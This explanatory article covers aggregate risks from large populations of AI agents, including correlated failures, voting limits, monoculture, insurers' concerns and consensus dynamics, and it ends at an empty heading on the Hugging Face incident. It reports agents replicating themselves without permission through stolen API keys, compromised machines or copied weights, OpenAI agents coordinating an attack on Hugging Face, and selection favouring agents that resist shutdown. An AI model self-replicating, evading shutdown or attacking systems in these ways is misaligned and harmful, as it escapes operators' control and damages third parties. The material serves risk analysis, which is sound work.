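# Aggregate risks from populations of copied or self-replicating AI agents

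## Copies, variants and populations of AI agents

An AI agent is a running AI system that takes actions, such as executing code, sending messages or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text for a person to read. Companies now run thousands of agents, often from one underlying model, and researchers have begun to test whether agents could set up more agents without permission. The aggregate risk of a population of agents is the probability distribution of the total harm its members may cause. This risk can be high even when the risk from each agent is low, because agents may fail for the same reason at the same time, pass errors to one another, or multiply until even rare failures become common. Most of the mathematics for studying these effects is older than AI and comes from probability theory and population biology.

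### What an agent consists of

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent systems, combines elements of several definitions without choosing one. *SIA* (2026), which describes a method for agents that improve themselves, divides an agent into a language model, whose weights are numbers set during training, and a scaffold or harness around the model. The scaffold includes the system prompt (fixed text that precedes every call to the model), the code that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file or running a program, and the code that extracts a final answer.

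*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) distinguishes the parts of an agent that must last from those an operator can replace. The lasting parts are an identity file, a private memory and a versioned body of code, prompts, tools and policies. The operator can replace the language model, the software that calls it and the host machine. On this view, an agent can change its model and remain the same agent. This makes the distinction awkward for assessing risk, since a new model may behave differently with the same notes and instructions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) mentions one such change, in which the company moved its agents to a further-trained version of their model partway through the project.

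Someone who copies an agent can take its weights, its configuration files, or its notes. Copying only the weights preserves what the model learned in training, including any flaws, but not the agent's instructions. Adding the configuration files gives the new agent the same tools and task description. Adding the notes gives it the old agent's unfinished plans and mistakes.

A copy of an agent is another agent with the same model and starting configuration. Copies diverge as they work on different tasks and write different notes. A variant is a type of agent that differs from others in a trait that its successors inherit, such as an altered system prompt. A lineage consists of an agent and all its descendants.

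Agents are harder to count than files. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model, the agent's configuration and the running process, and one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether this counts as one agent, because all the copies began identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. To assign legal liability, courts would need to find the human behind each action and, they argue, also tell apart the AI systems that pursue different goals.

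In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active systems, not machines or processes, to model population growth. If a controller directs several subagents and they all function together as a single system, Crawley and Tanaka count them once. Weights copied onto a new server add nothing to the count until a system is running there that can help create more systems. This rule suits a growth model, but it would undercount the opportunities for error in a group of subagents that each edit separate files, so the right count depends on the harm in question.

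### Populations that operators start, and populations that start themselves

Operators, the companies or people running the agents, deliberately started most of today's large populations. In September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on famous open problems in mathematics. The group that produced its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Agents could message others in their own group, and this group sent 2.7 million messages before reaching its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. A related problem had taken nearly 100 agents roughly 50 hours.

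Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure covers only one internal platform, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the company's most-used, so it excludes any agents running elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's number differs in that it describes a single group working on one problem.

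The operator of such a population decides how many agents run and can, at least in principle, stop them. This changes when agents start other agents themselves. Some of this is routine, as when an agent with a large task starts helpers and divides the work among them. *From Text to Life* (2024) treats such "siblings" as an early form of self-replication, which it defines loosely as a system making a copy of itself or its components. A narrower definition is more useful for assessing risk, in which an agent self-replicates only if it sets up, without human help, another working agent that can do the same. Helpers that run inside software the operator controls and stop when they finish their share do not meet this definition.

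A population that did meet it could grow without anyone's permission. Crawley and Tanaka write that agents might run new agents on stolen API keys (the credentials that give access to a company's models), install a freely downloadable model on computers they have broken into, or copy their own weights to an outside server. The new agents need not be exact copies, and a population could also recruit AI systems that were already running.

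Artificial-life research has studied self-replication since John von Neumann's work on automata, and computer viruses already copy themselves. The concern about language-model agents took its present form in 2023, when ARC Evals (later METR) proposed the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The term refers to an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles. The group's four simple agents completed only the easiest of 12 relevant tasks, but it cautioned that the tests could not rule out this ability in near-future agents. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) explains that copying matters in this threat model because it would turn one system into many.

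### Average harm and the chance of a large loss

Suppose that ten copies of an agent each have a 10% chance of failing at some job, and that each failure costs $1,000. The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With N agents, a chance p that each one fails, and an average harm h per failure:

expected total harm = N × p × h = 10 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,000

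The result is the same whether or not the failures are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. It therefore doesn't measure how likely a very large loss is. The ten copies might fail independently, or they might share a flaw that one kind of input triggers in all of them, so that either every copy fails or none does.

| Ten agents, each with a 10% chance of failing | Independent failures | All fail together |
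| --- | --- | --- |
| No failures | 34.9% | 90% |
| Exactly one | 38.7% | 0% |
| Two to four | 26.2% | 0% |
| Five or more | 0.16% | 10% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of that number | 0.9 | 9 |

An operator who could absorb a loss of $4,000 but not $5,000 would be ruined about once in 600 jobs in the independent case and once in ten in the other. Anyone who looked only at a typical day would probably prefer the second case, since nothing goes wrong in nine jobs out of ten.

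Variance measures this spread. It is the average squared distance of the outcome from its expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical departure. The cases between the two extremes need one more quantity, the failure correlation ρ, which runs here from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always coincide. If one copy has failed, the chance that a given other copy has failed too is p + ρ(1 − p). In the example that is 10% when ρ is 0, 55% when ρ is 0.5, and 100% when ρ is 1. When every pair of agents has the same correlation,

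variance of the number of failures = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The term in square brackets is important because it multiplies the correlation by the size of the population. If 10,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is ten. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and the chance of more than 30 failures is below one in a million. A correlation of 0.01, which a test on a few agents could hardly detect, raises the standard deviation to about 32.

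The chance of a very large loss depends on what makes the failures coincide, so it cannot be worked out from the variance or ρ alone. For the ten agents, a ρ of 0.1 could arise in at least two ways. In the first, the copies all succeed or all fail together on one job in ten and fail independently on the rest. All ten then fail on about 1% of jobs. In the second, one job in ten is hard, and each agent has about a 38% chance of failing on it, against 7% on ordinary jobs, with the failures otherwise independent. The average failure rate and the correlation are the same as in the first case, but all ten agents fail together on fewer than one in 100,000 jobs.

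The formula for expected harm assumes that each failure does the same harm however many others occur. This is often false. For example, one failed backup is a nuisance, but ten may mean that the data is gone. If total harm grew with the square of the number of failures, so that ten at once did a hundred times the damage of one, correlation would raise the average harm as well as its spread. The expected harm in the example would be $1,900 with independent failures and $10,000 with simultaneous ones.

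### From a tolerable agent to an intolerable population

A rare event can become routine when agents make enough decisions. Anthropic screens every action its agents propose before it takes effect, and in August 2026 the screening blocked about one decision in 47,000. CNA reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which means over 21,000 blocked actions. These blocks are not harms, and some may have been false alarms. The effect is simple multiplication, so an operator who knows N, p and h can plan for it. Three other routes to aggregate risk are harder to plan for, because each undermines one of the assumptions behind this calculation.

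Shared causes of failure raise ρ without changing N, p or h. Copies with the same weights have the same weaknesses, so one bad input can make them all fail even if they never communicate.

When agents influence each other, p depends on what the other agents have done. An agent may adopt the error in another agent's message or the aim behind it, in which case a failure rate measured on an agent working alone no longer applies. In the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate.

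Growth with selection makes N uncertain and lets p change over time. If agents leave successors, the variants that leave the most come to dominate, and the average behaviour of the population can change even though no individual agent has changed. A variant's fitness is the expected number of successors it leaves in its environment. Calling a variant fit does not imply approval, since it may be fit because it does useful work that people want more of, or because it is hard to shut down.

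In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list correlated failures among similar agents, the spread of errors and selection pressures among other dangers. They class the first two as network effects and the third as a separate risk factor. They explain that such populations arise because training a leading model is very expensive and duplicating it is easy, so developers can spread the cost over millions of instances. Yet they observe that developers build and test their systems in isolation.

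Testing agents in small groups would close only part of that gap. Crawley and Tanaka distinguish the safety of a single agent or a fixed-size group from "ecological safety", the safety of a population whose size can change. In their model, a small group of cooperating agents can shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows. They describe the model as a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. It implies that passing a safety test in a small group would not show that the same agents are safe to deploy in the thousands.

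## Why identical copies fail at the same time

Two copies of an agent can fail together without communicating, because whatever made one fail is usually present in the other.

### Causes that copies share

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the weights. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives the example of a single malicious prompt or unusual case that makes all the agents in a system fail at once. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list this among six ways groups of agents fail and call it "monoculture collapse".

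Agents can also fail together for reasons other than shared weights. Separate models can learn the same errors if their developers train them on much of the same text. Copies with the same instructions all have to interpret the same ambiguous phrase, such as "delete old files", and copies that rely on the same search tool may all read the same wrong page. An update can introduce a flaw that was absent when the operator tested the agents, and the update usually reaches every copy quickly.

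A flaw in the weights has no effect until an input triggers it. If 1,000 copies are handling unrelated customer requests, a shared flaw may cause a few failures a day that look unrelated. It causes a mass failure only when many copies encounter the trigger at the same time, for example on a particular date or after a popular website changes its layout. A faulty update can break every copy, whatever its task. Either event is a shared shock, meaning one that affects every copy at once. The failure correlation ρ therefore depends on the copies' work as well as their design, and a value estimated for one task may be wrong for another.

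Even on the same input, copies do not always give the same output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random. On any one job, then, identical copies have the same chance q of failing, and separate luck decides which of them do. They tend to fail together because q is close to zero on most jobs and high on a few. If p is the average of q over all jobs,

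ρ = variance of q / [p × (1 − p)]

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) observed this pattern directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to roughly estimate various quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers from teams of up to 30 copies before the copies communicated. After subtracting the average error on each question in each run, they found almost no correlation between teammates' errors (between −0.010 and 0.032). Across all the questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, because the model missed the same questions in the same direction. About 17% of the shared error in the median model arose because all 15 models skewed their estimates towards about one million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

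### How correlation changes the number of failures

The variance formula in the previous section follows from counting pairs. Let each copy score 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

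Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fraction of copies that fail. For M independent copies that variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent copies:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Hidden Clones* (2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965 in work on survey sampling. As N grows, N_eff rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 is worth about ten independent members.

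If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing on a job, the expected number of failures is 10 whatever ρ is. The standard deviation is about 3 if the copies fail independently and about 32 if ρ is 0.1. Calculating the chance of a particular number of failures also requires an assumption about how q varies between jobs. The beta-binomial model assumes that q follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, here p(1/ρ − 1) = 0.09 and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1) = 8.91. With these parameters, q is almost zero on most jobs and occasionally large. The last column of the table uses a case from the previous section with the same ρ, in which, on one job in ten, the copies all succeed or all fail together.

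| 1,000 copies, each with a 1% chance of failing | Independent | ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial | ρ = 0.1, all or nothing on one job in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| No failures | 0.004% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 failures | almost 100% | 32% | 90% |
| 100 or more | almost 0% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.1% |

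Correlation lowers the chance that at least one copy fails on a job but raises the chance that many fail together. In the beta-binomial case, the chance of at least one failure drops from nearly 100% to 35%, but the jobs with failures average about 29 each. This makes the danger easy to miss in testing. An operator who ran the whole population on 20 jobs would have about a 59% chance of never seeing 100 failures at once, and would probably see a dozen or so jobs with no failures.

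As with the ten agents earlier, the chance of losing every copy depends on the shared cause as well as ρ. A confusing document might make failure somewhat more likely, while a broken update might make it certain.

### Backups and majority votes

Engineers add backups on the assumption that one will work when another fails. If an agent and its backup each fail on 1% of jobs independently, both fail on one job in 10,000. If their failures are correlated, the probability that both fail is p × [p + ρ(1 − p)], where p is the failure rate of each and ρ is the correlation. That gives about one job in 900 when ρ is 0.1 and one in 111 when ρ is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9 the backup is hardly worth running, because the agent alone fails on one job in 100.

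Majority voting has the same weakness. Three agents that each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time if they err independently, and 10% of the time if they always err together. With independent errors and an accuracy above one half, adding voters pushes the error rate towards zero, a result that goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century. *Odds Law* proves that when voters share causes of error, the majority of a growing number of voters ends up wrong on exactly those questions where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If one question in 20 is like that for a model, a million copies will still get about one in 20 wrong. Voting works well for a model that is right 60% of the time on every question, because most of its copies will then get each question right.

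Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much error remains. In their basic model each agent's judgement depends on a hidden score, part of which is common to all the agents. If one agent has accuracy a, and r is the correlation between hidden scores, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a = 80% and r = 0.6 the majority errs about 14% of the time, against 20% for a single agent. The hidden correlation r is not the same as ρ. When agents fail half the time, an r of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.41, and for rarer failures ρ is lower still.

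Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they ran one model several times, the median hidden correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three runs was almost no better than a single run. Pairs of models from different families averaged about 0.6. Changing the number of votes required for approval helped more, since wrongly accepting an item may do more or less harm than wrongly rejecting it. Choosing that number as if errors were independent reduced the expected loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and allowing for the measured correlations brought the reduction to about 16%.

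Averaging numerical answers has similar limits. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, a team of 30 copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If each answer had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the copies disagree more but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

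Agreement among copies can also mislead their supervisor. If the copies reviewing a piece of work share a blind spot, they all approve the same mistake, and the supervisor may take their agreement as confirmation. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimity on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers write N programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. The method relies on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

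Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Many of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot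 that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities had faults in common, so studying at the same university cannot fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson argued that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts when it assumes that versions fail independently. They didn't conclude that the method never works, and they warned that other applications might behave differently. Advocates of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

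These were 27 different people, so the result suggests that a common task is enough to produce correlated failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The faults clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

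A majority vote among three programs still cut the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But most of these trios mixed programs from different models, so they are a poor guide to how identical copies would perform. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed-model and single-model groups on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

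### Mistakes that different models share

Using different models is not an easy remedy, because they often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a public HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice would produce agreement a third of the time, since each question has three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

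This measure describes how alike two failures are once both have happened, whereas ρ describes how often they happen together. Both affect the outcome of a vote, since a correct minority may win if the wrong voters split across several options.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More surprisingly, agreement rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them. Part of the trend may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and may attract the more accurate models.

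Using one model to check another's work is also a form of redundancy. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade the other models, using its own answers as the key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

More recent tests of voting support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of models as judges, found that the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06%.

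Most of these results come from short questions with known answers, and many come from small models. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off the extended reasoning that newer models do before they answer. Leading agents working on long tasks could fail in more similar or less similar ways than these results suggest.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with shared components. A shock can then affect all of them at once, but Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even without a shock. For example, suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, and an algorithm ranks those applicants more accurately than either firm's staff. Each firm then has a reason to adopt it. If both do, they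 hire from the same ranking, so a strong applicant whom the algorithm underrates is underrated by both firms. Under some conditions, the loss of an independent second evaluation outweighs the gain in accuracy.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes, so that the same people get bad outcomes from all of them. Shared training data reliably had this effect in the experiments. Shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on how they were adapted. The failures of two agents built on the same foundation model may therefore be less similar than their shared origin suggests.

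Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates for every firm. Monoculture, in which all the firms used one model, also had a benefit. When each applicant could take only one job, those who were hired got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose.

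Critics doubt that monoculture is generally harmful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that the common algorithm could combine many different algorithms. It would then have as much information as a varied market and could do as well or better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) limits how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose to monoculture, and finds no grave risk in the settings it models. These are good replies to a claim about average quality, but they are less relevant to rare disasters, since a combined algorithm that every firm used would still be a single system that one bad update could break.

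### Mixing models as a remedy

Mixing models reduces correlation, which in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data fell from 0.906 between copies of one model to 0.591 between different models. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty answers from a single model. Combining five models of similar accuracy produced an error 6.6% lower than the average for single-model teams. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The members' accuracy predicted a team's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between them hardly predicted it at all. An operator who adds weaker models for variety may therefore increase the team's error.

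Mixing models also changes which losses are likely. Suppose each model has one flaw that makes all its copies fail on the same 1% of jobs, and the flaws of different models are unrelated. An operator divides 1,000 agents equally among the models.

| Number of models | Chance that any agents fail | Fewest that fail when some do | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
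| 2 | 2% | 500 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 100 | almost 0% |

The expected number of failures is 10 in every row. With more models, total failure becomes much rarer, but partial failure becomes more common because there are more separate flaws for an input to trigger. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm. A service that can run on half its agents is much safer with two models than with one. If one agent could do the damage alone, for example by publishing a password, the second model nearly doubles the risk. An attacker who needs to fool only one agent would also have more models to try. Real models share some flaws, so both the benefit and the added risk of mixing them would be smaller than in the table.

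Other kinds of variety may be more useful than a second language model. Gradient Institute recommends human review and checks based on fixed rules, which are less likely to have a language model's blind spots. Operators can also install an update on a few copies first and wait before updating the rest, so that a bad update need not reach the whole population.

### Insurers and simultaneous claims

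Insurance depends on losses that are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim. It expects 100 claims, and if losses are independent the standard deviation is about 10, so it can set premiums and reserves with some confidence. If the correlation between any two policies' claims (ρ) is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. Selling more policies would not help much, because the portfolio already spreads risk about as well as ten independent policies, which is the limit at that correlation.

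People in the insurance industry have raised this concern about AI since late 2025. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. A newsletter article, *The coverage gap*, quotes him calling this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" and adds that AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately.

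Standard contract language followed in January 2026, when Verisk, whose forms most US commercial insurers use, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains the concern that an AI system may repeat a mistake across a company's whole customer base before anyone notices, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one customer.

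Besides correlation, insurers cite the breadth of the technology and the growing number of lawsuits as reasons for these exclusions. None of these accounts includes an insurer's estimate of ρ. Insurers have not withdrawn from the market altogether. The law firm Jones Day advises in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. Some insurers also sell special policies, but with low limits. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, an eighth of the single loss that Kalinich thought the industry could absorb.

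## How interacting copies spread errors and shared aims

Copies can also fail together because one changes what the others do. Unlike a flaw they all share, this influence can change each copy's failure rate p as well as the failure correlation ρ.

Suppose each of ten copies makes a certain mistake 1% of the time when working alone. One copy finishes first and saves its result in a shared file, which the other nine read. If the result is wrong, each reader has a 50% chance of adopting the mistake. The expected number of mistaken copies then rises from 0.1 to about 0.145, so a test of one copy working alone would underestimate both the average harm and the chance of a large loss. Sharing results can also reduce errors if the readers notice the mistake and correct it.

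Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well the company's models judge what other agents tell them. In the first, an agent made decisions such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

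In the second experiment, groups of four agents discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, but Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups of the other models in 17–36%. As in studies of human groups, discussion tended to settle on what everyone already knew.

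### Naming games and group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game, a simple model of influence, to study how the size of a group affects what it agrees on. Two randomly chosen agents meet, and each picks one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and its instructions do not mention a wider group. All the agents in a group run on the same model, either QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

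The researchers simulated large groups because running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much. An agent that remembers at most five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory. The simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. For smaller groups, the simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

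The researchers compared the word an agent preferred before interacting with other agents with the word its group finally agreed on. In groups of 24, interaction often amplified an existing preference. It could also create one. GPT-4o and Llama agents were individually neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups agreed on "African" more often than not. Sometimes interaction reversed the preference, as when agents individually leaned towards "straight" over "gay" but their groups tended to agree on "gay". The direction depended on the model. Individual agents of all four models leaned almost equally between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

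Standard naming-game theory assumes fixed preferences and predicts only that interaction amplifies them. Language models differ because their choices depend on what they remember. A model might slightly prefer one word when its memory is empty but switch more readily to the other word once it has seen both. After the opening meetings, only the second tendency matters.

Larger groups had more predictable outcomes. The table shows GPT-4o's results for "White" and "African". The last column is calculated from the middle one, for ten groups that never communicate with each other.

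| Agents in the group | Chance of agreeing on "African" | Chance that ten separate groups all agree on the same word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | over 95% |

If the favoured choice were harmful, splitting a large population into isolated groups would give little protection, because each group would probably settle on the same choice on its own.

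In a small group, a few lucky early matches can settle the outcome. In a large one, luck averages out and the model's typical responses decide. Flint and colleagues described the limit of an infinitely large group with the equation

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The equation contains no chance events, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. In some cases agreement on either word would be stable once the group had reached it, but a large group starting with empty memories reaches only one of them.

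The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama, choosing between "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen, choosing between "Black" and "White"). Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. A test on a small group could therefore fail to predict what a large group will do, or suggest the opposite. Large Llama groups never reached agreement when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

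Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between what individuals prefer and what the group chooses, which need not conflict with human values. They picked word pairs they expected to reveal bias, and any agent could interact with any other. The effect of group size remained when agents could add short explanations of their choices, but the researchers had not fully tested whether reversals also remained.

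### When agreement is a matter of chance

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks why agents agree at all if they have no preference and get no reward for agreeing. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of saying each word. A speaker says a word drawn at random from its probabilities, and a listener moves its own probabilities towards that word:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × word heard

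Suppose that every agent is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat", and that the adaptation rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.2. If the first speaker says "dog", the listener then has a 60% chance of saying "dog". The listener has treated an arbitrary choice as evidence, and such accidents can build up until the whole group agrees. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, by analogy with the random drift of gene frequencies in a population. If agents could pass on their full probabilities instead of a single word, they would all stay at 50%.

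A slight bias towards one word changes the odds. If a group of N agents sends m words per message and the bias has strength h, the chance that the favoured word wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = m × N × h / α

With α = 0.2, one word per message and h = 0.01, an undecided agent says the favoured word 50.25% of the time, a bias few tests would detect. A group of 8 would agree on that word about 60% of the time, a group of 80 about 98% of the time, and a group of 800 practically always. Bias starts to outweigh luck at around α/(m × h) agents, or 20 in this example. In experiments with GPT-4o, groups of 8 chose "dog" in some runs and "cat" in others, while groups of 800 consistently chose "cat".

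Luck matters more when agents adapt faster, because each random word moves the listener further, and it matters less when messages are longer. The model also predicts that the number of interactions needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size, and groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents came close to this. The agents can reach agreement through luck or a tiny bias, without pooling any knowledge.

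### Agents that can see the majority

According to ScienceAlert, a 2026 study by De Marzo and colleagues in *Science Advances* tested a more direct kind of influence. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Most of the ten models, from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, tended to join the majority. The researchers found that they could describe the strength of this tendency with one number per model, which they call the majority force. They also found that the groups followed the same equations as atoms aligning in a magnet.

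Groups of agents became extremely unlikely to reach agreement above a certain size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest in the study.

These limits do not necessarily contradict the naming-game results, where the outcome became more certain as groups grew. De Marzo's team measured whether a group agrees at all, while the naming game mainly shows which option wins when it does. The agents also had different information, and Flint and colleagues treat groups whose members can see the whole population as a separate case. Agents given a shared dashboard may therefore behave differently as a group from agents that talk in pairs.

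De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, conformity alone had moved groups of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states, and that reversing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply undo it. If this holds more widely, removing the original influence would not be enough to repair a group. However, most of the models in these consensus experiments are much less advanced than current ones, and the agents' choices had no consequences.

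### The Hugging Face incident

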